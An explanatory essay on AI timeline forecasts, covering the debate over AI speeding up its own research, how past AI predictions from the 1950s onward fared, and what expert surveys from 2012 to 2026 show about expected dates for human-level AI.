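Many believers think the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work won't matter for long, because AI needs to become good at only one job, AI research. If AI systems can improve that research, it will produce better systems, which will improve it further. The version that divides researchers most assumes a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. AI systems would find ways to use both more efficiently, and the gains would continue through many rounds before fading, perhaps producing ten years of progress in about six months. Sceptics expect AI to speed up research much as earlier tools did, and think some other part of the process will soon limit progress.

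In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate work like its own, or the standards might change when a new version takes over the rating. The rise is probably too steep for such errors to explain all of it, but 26 percent is only a rough estimate.

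METR staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is better evidence than the index because METR is independent and was estimating progress rather than how much work Claude does. But the estimate covers only well-scoped tasks, and much of the work on which the agents in the Kirgis study failed was not well-scoped.

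Patel also cites OpenAI's figures showing that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 worth a day by the end of August. These figures reflect how much the researchers value the agents, or how cheaply the company provides them, but don't measure what the researchers achieved. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

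If AI research were speeding itself up in a feedback loop, the multiplier on research speed would keep rising, from two to perhaps four and then ten, without a matching rise in staff or chips. A single doubling isn't enough to show this, because a good tool could double the speed once without raising it further. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, objected in September that the results didn't fit the pattern of a feedback loop, since on his reading AI's performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat.

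Believers reasonably reply that the effect should be modest until AI can do nearly all the work. By the formula for software, if AI can't speed up half of the research process, even infinitely fast AI researchers only double the overall rate. Getting ten years of progress in six months requires a twentyfold speed-up, so the part that AI can't speed up has to shrink to 5 percent or less. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team agreed that partial automation would speed up research, but not dramatically. Slow growth in 2026 is therefore roughly what both sides expected, and Naam's objection counts most against people who think the explosion has already begun.

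AI research needs expensive experiments, which could set a permanent limit of this kind. Believers answer that better researchers would choose better experiments and learn more from small, cheap ones.

Patel argues that mathematics previews what will happen. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, which they can find out without understanding why. They have also made much of their progress by combining existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's LLMs. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because its main ingredient, a method called attention, was already known. AI is good at connecting existing ideas and can try them tirelessly.

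This is the most persuasive part of the case for a feedback loop, and the Riemann proof, which came a week after Patel's essay, made it stronger. But the comparison leaves out that checking even a huge proof takes modest computing power, while testing a new method for training leading models can take a great deal. It is also easier to see that two ideas belong together after someone has combined them.

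### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the feedback loop in late November 2026 in a conversation hosted by Dwarkesh Patel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that they mainly disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. He reports Erdil's estimate as about 20 percent and Kokotajlo's as over 50. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a slightly lower estimate, 10 to 20 percent, for a slightly longer period, the next three years.

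Erdil doesn't rule out the feedback loop, but he thinks the evidence is too weak to make it likely. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are close to automating the whole research process and gives them a slightly better than even chance of doing so in 2027. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and current weaknesses to disappear quickly. One such weakness is that models need far more data than people do to learn something. LeCun and Chollet see this inefficiency as a sign that the industry needs a different method, while Kokotajlo thinks automated researchers would solve it.

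Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, falls between them. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

Erdil is sceptical about the feedback loop, but his forecasts would have seemed bold not long ago. His median date for the full automation of work is now 2040. In 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about three decades away, so he has moved a long way towards the believers, even allowing for the different wording. A median of 2040 is consistent with a 20 percent chance of an explosion before 2029, because he thinks progress will probably be steady but might be very fast. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop for PC games, and control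 robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The difference between 20 and 50 percent is smaller than it sounds. Erdil's 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, so evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise his estimate to 50 percent.

The end of 2027 will provide some evidence. Suppose that Kokotajlo gives a 55 percent chance to the full automation of AI research during 2027, and that someone with Erdil's outlook gives 10 percent. (The second figure is an assumption for the sake of the calculation.) A person who began the year equally torn between their views would update as follows:

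- If AI companies do automate their research in 2027, her confidence in Kokotajlo's view should rise to 0.55/(0.55 + 0.10), or about 85 percent.
- If they don't, it should fall to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.90), or about 33 percent.

An uneventful 2027 would weaken Kokotajlo's case without refuting it, because he always thought there was a decent chance of such a year. Several uneventful years would weaken it much more.

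Full automation is a late signal, and governments might want an earlier one. Sarma and colleagues think anyone assuming a long timeline should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26 percent isn't directly comparable with the second threshold, because Claude might lead a project and still depend on people for essential parts of it.

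### Adoption or ability

Even if AI becomes much more capable, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to delay its effects for decades, whereas *AI 2027* predicts that AI's abilities will determine how soon those effects arrive. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, superintelligence in *AI 2027* emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, while each advance in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on real-world experience with the previous one.

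One might expect two such different theories to disagree about next year. In July 2025 some of the people involved attended a two-day workshop and tried to find short-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they couldn't. The joint statement grew out of that failure. It uses "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything people can do faster and more cheaply. Besides agreeing that benchmarks would soon saturate, both groups accepted the following:

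- Until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology and spread gradually.
- Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within the next decade.
- It probably won't arrive before 2029. Even at the end of that year, AI might not be reliable at simple tasks such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

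They also agreed on six points about safety and policy, which don't bear on when strong AI will arrive.

Their remaining differences concern the longer term. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also doubt that anyone could build strong AGI in a laboratory. In their view, whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on the environment it works in, so its developers would need to learn from its use in the world, which would limit the speed of progress. They expect the same need for real-world data to hold back AI that improves AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both these speed limits and the idea that advanced AI would spread slowly.

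Some of the shared forecasts already look too cautious. Both groups expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly contradict that forecast, because Alpöge chose the approach, but it came close more than two years before that date. A year after agreeing that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, Kokotajlo now gives better than even odds that AI will surpass every human expert before then.

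Both sides can use the Riemann proof as evidence. Claude and Alpöge found it in about six weeks, and checkers confirmed it in a day. Mathematicians took much longer to understand it, teach it and work out what else follows from it, and the Clay Institute's rules alone add at least two years. This slower stage fits the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

But AI also helped with the slow part. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude's help, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to help him write an explanation for human readers. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages and still incomplete. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted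 a six-page account of the main argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). If AI can shorten the work of adapting to AI, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to how long that work will take. But mathematicians are unusually free to adopt a new result, because they don't need a regulator's approval or a new factory, and misunderstanding a proof for a month doesn't hurt anyone.

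Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop on which Kokotajlo relies. The second crux therefore partly settles the third. *AI 2027* would look less plausible if companies fully automated their research and the resulting systems still needed years of use in hospitals, offices and factories before they could match the people who work there.

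| Crux | Believers' prediction | Sceptics' prediction | Deciding observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do test results carry over to unfamiliar problems and real work? | Systems that saturate hard tests soon finish long, open-ended projects | Test scores keep rising much faster than finished work | Whether experts accept AI's open-ended research when they don't know who did it |
| Does AI speed up AI research enough to feed on itself? | Full automation of AI research within a few years, then a sharp acceleration | A useful speed-up that levels off as experiments, data or judgement become the limit | Whether the speed-up keeps growing when staff and chips don't |
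| Does ability or adoption set the pace? | AI companies reach strong AI through their own research, before most of society has adapted | Strong AI requires long experience of real use, and its effects take decades | Whether a system developed mainly inside a laboratory can do unfamiliar jobs as well as experienced people |

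## How past predictions by both sides turned out

People have been forecasting the future of AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. To score a forecast fairly, we need a claim, a deadline, an outcome and the forecaster's original words. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that people unconsciously edit their memories and recall having been right when they were wrong, so a forecaster's later account of what they meant is poor evidence. A claim that came true after its deadline still counts as a miss, though a delay of two years is less serious than one of thirty.

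### The founders of AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture that he had written with Allen Newell, another pioneer of AI. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes its four predictions, all for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after the deadline.
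- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. None had by 1967. A good candidate came in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra about 60 years old. Even then, people had supplied the statement to prove.
- A computer would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. Simon named no critics and set no standard, so nobody can settle this one.
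- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Some influential theories did, but most did not.

Three of the predictions missed, and one was too vague to score. Simon defended them in an e-mail exchange, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He was right about the direction of progress in chess, but he forecast ten years and it took 40. The lecture's boldest claim, that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", had no deadline.

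Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this prediction to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many original forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The prediction failed whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because Simon also said people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This reading seems too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than in other jobs. Simon was explaining how people and machines would divide the work, and he still thought machines would be technically capable of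 all of it.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his prediction was wrong.

A famous forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky probably shouldn't count against him, because the journalist who reported it was unreliable. In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it as soon as he saw the article, and later said Darrach had made it up. He had an obvious reason to disown a failed forecast, but Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that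 a robot called Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

### Kurzweil, Hinton and *AI 2027*

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is unusually easy to check, because it gives long lists of predictions for particular years. Armstrong and colleagues split those for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. They allowed some leeway, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Later, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements about 2019, with results reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

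| Predictions for | True | Weakly true | Could not decide | Weakly false | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 27% | 15% | 11% | 14% | 32% |
| 2019 | 12% | 12% | 10% | 15% | 52% |

Of Kurzweil's predictions for ten years ahead, 42 percent turned out true or weakly true, which is respectable because many were quite specific. For his predictions twenty years ahead, the figure fell to 24 percent. Failed predictions about virtual reality accounted for much of the drop. For example, he expected phone calls in 2019 to include three-dimensional images so convincing that the caller would seem to be in the room. He did much better in predicting that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about privacy.

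Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned himself rated 102 out of 108 predictions correct in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model of steadily improving computers deserves more trust than his judgement, because he doesn't seem to learn from his mistakes. Most of the scored predictions were about gadgets and habits, so they are only indirect evidence about strong AI. His best-known forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, hasn't reached its deadline.

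In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower prediction. He told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Programs can now match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as detecting signs of cancer on mammograms. But hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones, and following Hinton's advice would have worsened a shortage. In 2025 he said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, which would have been a much better forecast.

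Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded *AI 2027* themselves, as Kurzweil did with his predictions, but they concluded that they had been too optimistic about speed. Early in 2026 they estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, while most of their qualitative predictions were on track. At that rate, two years of the scenario would take about three. One year is a short test, and the scenario's most important predictions concern later years.

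### A bet on chess

Most of the two sides' predictions are hard to compare, but a bet made in 1968 tested both sides on the same question. David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet several AI researchers, including John McCarthy, that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. McCarthy staked £250. He wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his reply to James Lighthill's 1973 report criticising AI research, that he would be disappointed if programs weren't good enough to beat Levy by 1978, "though not extremely surprised". Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the leading program of the day. In 1989 he lost all four games of a match to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue.

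Levy was right to doubt that it would happen in ten years. Someone who had bet that it would never happen would have lost.

McCarthy was also wrong about how programs would improve. He expected that master-level chess would require programs to recognise patterns and ideas as human players do, not just search through moves better. But Deep Blue relied mainly on searching an enormous number of positions. By the time of his review, McCarthy had become wary of forecasts in general, and he complained about colleagues who thought they had found a general method for intelligence and published dates for what it would achieve.

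### Where sceptics were wrong

Hubert Dreyfus's record is mixed, though better than his opponents liked to admit. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with predicting in 1965 that the optimism of the time would fade and that decent chess programs were still a long way off. Whether he was right about chess depends on what "decent" means. Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, beat Dreyfus, a weak player, in 1967, but no program beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

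Dreyfus later maintained that he had never said machines couldn't do these things. But in 1965 he had written that "the boundary may be near" and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines with digital computers. He was right about the next decade or so and about why programs of that kind would struggle, particularly with ambiguous language. He didn't foresee that other methods would avoid the problems he described.

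In 1965, few readers would have had much reason to trust the sceptic Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, over the experts. Ten years earlier, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester had proposed the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. They knew more about computers than almost anyone, and their plan was careful and detailed. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth group should, by all reasonable measures, have been more reliable than Dreyfus, but it was not.

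In 2005 the sceptic Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected the share of people online to level off at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini report that about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet and that the figure is still rising. Modis had said that his estimate was only notional and that new data could change the curve. Even so, internet use was about the easiest case for this method, because the share of people online can't exceed 100 percent. If an experienced curve-fitter can set that ceiling too low, a ceiling on machine ability must be much harder to estimate.

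Panels of experts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress, though few of their members would call themselves sceptics. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. Their median estimate for when it would write a good high-school essay was 2026, but language models could do so by 2023. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on several tests. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13 percent by the middle of 2022. The actual best score was 50 percent, a level they hadn't expected until 2025.

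Experts also predicted some advances too early. Researchers in the same 2016 survey expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then. Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Kurzweil's about virtual reality were also too early. In recent years, forecasters have tended to be too cautious about what AI can do with text and mathematics, and too hopeful about physical skills and changes in how people work.

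### Michie's poll of 1972

Famous forecasts come from people confident enough to make them, so they may say little about what most researchers thought. Donald Michie, who ran an AI department at Edinburgh and had also bet against Levy, tried to find out. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll, taken the year before, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. Among other things, he asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser gives the results:

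| Time until adult human intelligence | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The first group's prediction had failed by 1992 and, by most definitions of strong AI, the second group's had failed by 2022. The largest group correctly expected a wait of more than 50 years, but the poll doesn't show how much longer they thought it would be.

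The typical answer was much more cautious than the quoted predictions from Simon and Minsky. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents thought human-level AI would take more than 20 years, though 59 percent expected it within 50, which puts the median date between 1992 and 2022. The sample was small, and Michie apparently didn't ask people how confident they were, so an answer of "more than 50 years" could have been a firm belief or a guess. Michie presented the results as subjective opinion because there was no objective basis for a forecast.

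By then many researchers had already seen early hopes fail. They might have answered the same poll quite differently ten years earlier, but nobody ran one then. The next expert survey on the question that Muehlhauser knew of was in 2005.

### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

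The forecasters had expressed their dates in many ways, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If someone gave a range, he used its midpoint. If someone gave a year with a 50 percent probability, he used that. He and Sotala then measured how far ahead each date lay when the forecaster chose it. They reported three main findings:

1. The dates were scattered widely. Gaps of fifty years between one expert's forecast and another's were common.
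2. Experts and non-experts made much the same forecasts. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away. Of the 33 others, 13 (39 percent) did.
3. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, all of them wrong, showed a similar pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to be bad at predicting when AI would arrive, because people develop good judgement when they find out quickly whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years doesn't. They also distinguished work that mainly needs effort, which managers can often schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where nobody knew how to predict when it would come.

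The second finding, which implied that AI researchers know nothing useful about when AI will arrive, was based on a mistake.

### The misread column

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), she traced the problem to a column that recorded how each person had reached their prediction, with possible entries including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The last seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's judgement without further argument. This label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts.

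The two groups were therefore badly mixed. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on what experts had told him could count as an expert. Marcus Hutter, a leading AGI theorist, was in the non-expert group, and Darrach was among the experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups because the database contained several predictions by each of them. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, but only after repeating the finding in the 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh.

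Armstrong then compared four groups according to what the forecasters actually did:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ. AGI researchers chose a date 10 to 25 years away twice as often as other AI researchers, and their predictions resembled those of futurists more than those of their colleagues in AI. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. The correction removes the evidence that experts and non-experts forecast alike, but it doesn't show that any group was accurate. Most of the predicted dates hadn't arrived, so nobody could tell whose were better.

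The sample also relies heavily on a few sources, a weakness that relabelling cannot fix. In an edited version with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the database had links to the futurists and knew where to find their forecasts. A search that started among machine-learning researchers might have produced different results.

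### Always twenty years away

The cluster of dates survived the correction in a weaker form. Every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that about twenty years is a convenient distance for a prediction because it is close enough to get attention but far enough away for several breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. It may also be about as long as the forecaster has left in his career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong. Armstrong and Sotala mention a similar explanation. They tested and rejected a different one, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

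The British mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly predicted that major advances in machine intelligence were roughly two decades away. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. He called his dates guesses and gave wide margins for two of them.

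This pattern could arise without self-interest. Someone who sees real progress but no clear route to the goal may honestly think that five years is too soon and fifty too pessimistic. The database doesn't record what forecasters privately believed, so we can't use it to separate honest forecasts from self-interested ones.

Bostrom's explanation, that forecasters choose dates too distant for them to be proved wrong during their careers, fits many current believers poorly. The heads of AI companies who expect AGI in two to five years will probably still be working when their dates arrive, and so will Kokotajlo. They may still be wrong for other reasons.

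### What the failures can prove

All 15 of the predictions that had come due by 2012 were wrong. This is weaker evidence against believers than it may seem, because every predicted date that passes before strong AI first arrives counts as a failure, however good the forecasts for later dates may be. For example, a 1998 prediction that strong AI would arrive in 2030 would not yet count as a success, even if it turns out to be exactly right.

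The same rule protects people who say that strong AI will never arrive, because only its arrival can prove them wrong. A tally of passed deadlines will therefore favour them unless strong AI arrives. Forecasts of particular tasks are fairer evidence, because either side can be wrong about them, and both have been.

People also remember confident predictions that failed more easily than cautious ones that succeeded, which distorts their view of the record. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications said nothing about how soon human-level AI would come. Researchers who expected a long wait may have seen less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs was unmoved by McCarthy and Minsky's optimistic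 case and asked of Minsky's bets, "Will I live so long?" Both Shannon and Pierce judged the following decades well, but they are rarely quoted.

People have also forgotten some of the believers' correct predictions. One bet that Pierce mocked was that a properly programmed computer could read printed letters faster than a person. Minsky had in mind the IBM 704, a 1950s machine, and nobody seems to have settled the bet on that machine. But computers have read print faster than people for decades.

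The usual story of repeated hype is also partly wrong. According to Muehlhauser, excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Senior researchers warned during the boom against expecting too much. The database contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec. The boom ended in disappointment, but this is weak evidence about forecasts of strong AI, because hardly anyone was making them.

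## What surveys show about who expects strong AI and when

Collections of published predictions over-represent people who like making predictions. Surveys can also reach researchers who don't publish predictions, because the organisers choose whom to ask by a set criterion, such as having published at a leading conference. But many people don't reply, and the wording of a question can shift the answers by decades.

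### The polls from 2012 to 2024

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when there would be a 50 percent chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first published in 2016) reports the poll.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 50 percent chance |
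|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median matches the AGI conferences' date partly because people at those conferences supplied 42 percent of the replies. A poll with more of the most-cited authors would probably have produced a later median. Only about 4 percent of respondents said the chance would never reach 50 percent.

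AI Impacts has tried to avoid this problem since 2016 by inviting everyone who published at certain leading venues in a given year. It started with two machine-learning conferences and has used six venues since 2023. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is also stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This may be why its first survey gave a much later date. The table shows when the combined forecast reaches a 50 percent chance of HLMI and of the full automation of labour.

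| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(For 2022, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first gave 2059 for HLMI, and some accounts still use that figure.)

The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024, so they can't reflect anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake.

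The large shift between 2022 and 2023 may have happened because ChatGPT came out between the surveys and changed many people's minds. A change in the sample doesn't seem to explain it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers from the four added venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics competition, the expected date came forward by one year on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 now had later dates than in 2016. Researchers might have thought the remaining steps towards HLMI would follow faster, but the answers are also consistent with a general change of mood.

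### Every task and every occupation

In the 2023 survey, the forecast for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the forecast for HLMI. This is strange, because HLMI seems to guarantee full automation:

1. HLMI exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
2. An occupation is a set of tasks, or perhaps one complex task.
3. So once HLMI exists, machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply.
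4. AI Impacts defines full automation as the point at which machines could do this. Nobody has to have built or bought them.

Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Both questions exclude jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, so those exceptions can't explain the gap. It is also unlikely that one question reached more sceptical people, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 respondents answering about HLMI and 774 about full automation.

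Grace and her co-authors say they don't know the cause, but they point to several differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a long economic collapse might then give a later date for full automation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the forecasts already differ in the near term, when there is less time for a disaster. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, so their figure for 2037 must lie between the two, perhaps around 30 percent. Even a one in three chance of disaster by then would lower that only to 20 percent, which is still double the 10 percent forecast for full automation by 2037.

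The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked people to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's job, or an even harder one, will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. If this is right, either the HLMI dates are too early because people forget the hard cases, or the full-automation dates are too late because people dwell on them.

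Respondents may also have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility or knowing which task to do next. The definition of HLMI arguably covers these too, but respondents may not have read it that way. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, took the gap as one of several signs that the answers contradict each other.

AI Impacts made a third estimate without using either phrase. It asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But this method assumes steady progress, and it dates each area of AI separately, so the last area to reach human level would take longer than the typical one.

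The gap narrowed to 56 years in the 2024 survey, which is still far too large to quote either date as what AI researchers expect. AI Impacts could easily test the explanations by asking some people about full automation without the list of occupations, and others about HLMI after showing them the list. If the list is responsible, the order of the two dates should reverse.

### From thousands of answers to one date

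The 2047 date also combines answers to two kinds of question about HLMI. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, such as the year by which HLMI would be 50 percent likely. It gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. The 50 percent date was 2040 with the first method and 2057 with the second. Asking for probabilities produced later dates in each of the surveys from 2016 to 2023.

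To combine the answers, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's three points and averages the curves. The date at which the average reaches 50 percent may differ from the date at which a typical researcher's curve does. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90, 40 and 20 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the group's date is 2047, even though two of the three think HLMI probably won't exist by then.

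*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how much these choices matter. It also combines the answers about HLMI with those about full automation. In the combined results, the median researcher thought human-level performance was 20 percent likely by 2048 and 80 percent likely by 2103. This is a better summary than 2047 alone because it makes the uncertainty obvious and doesn't depend on preferring one wording, though it can't show which wording better captures what people believe.

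### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions the same panel, which includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting other events. It also surveys the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the institute's latest results on strong AI, from a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

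The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

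The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives an overall chance of only 40 percent by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039. That chance reaches 50 percent around 2057 if it rises steadily between the published dates. The calculation is rough because it combines medians of separate answers.

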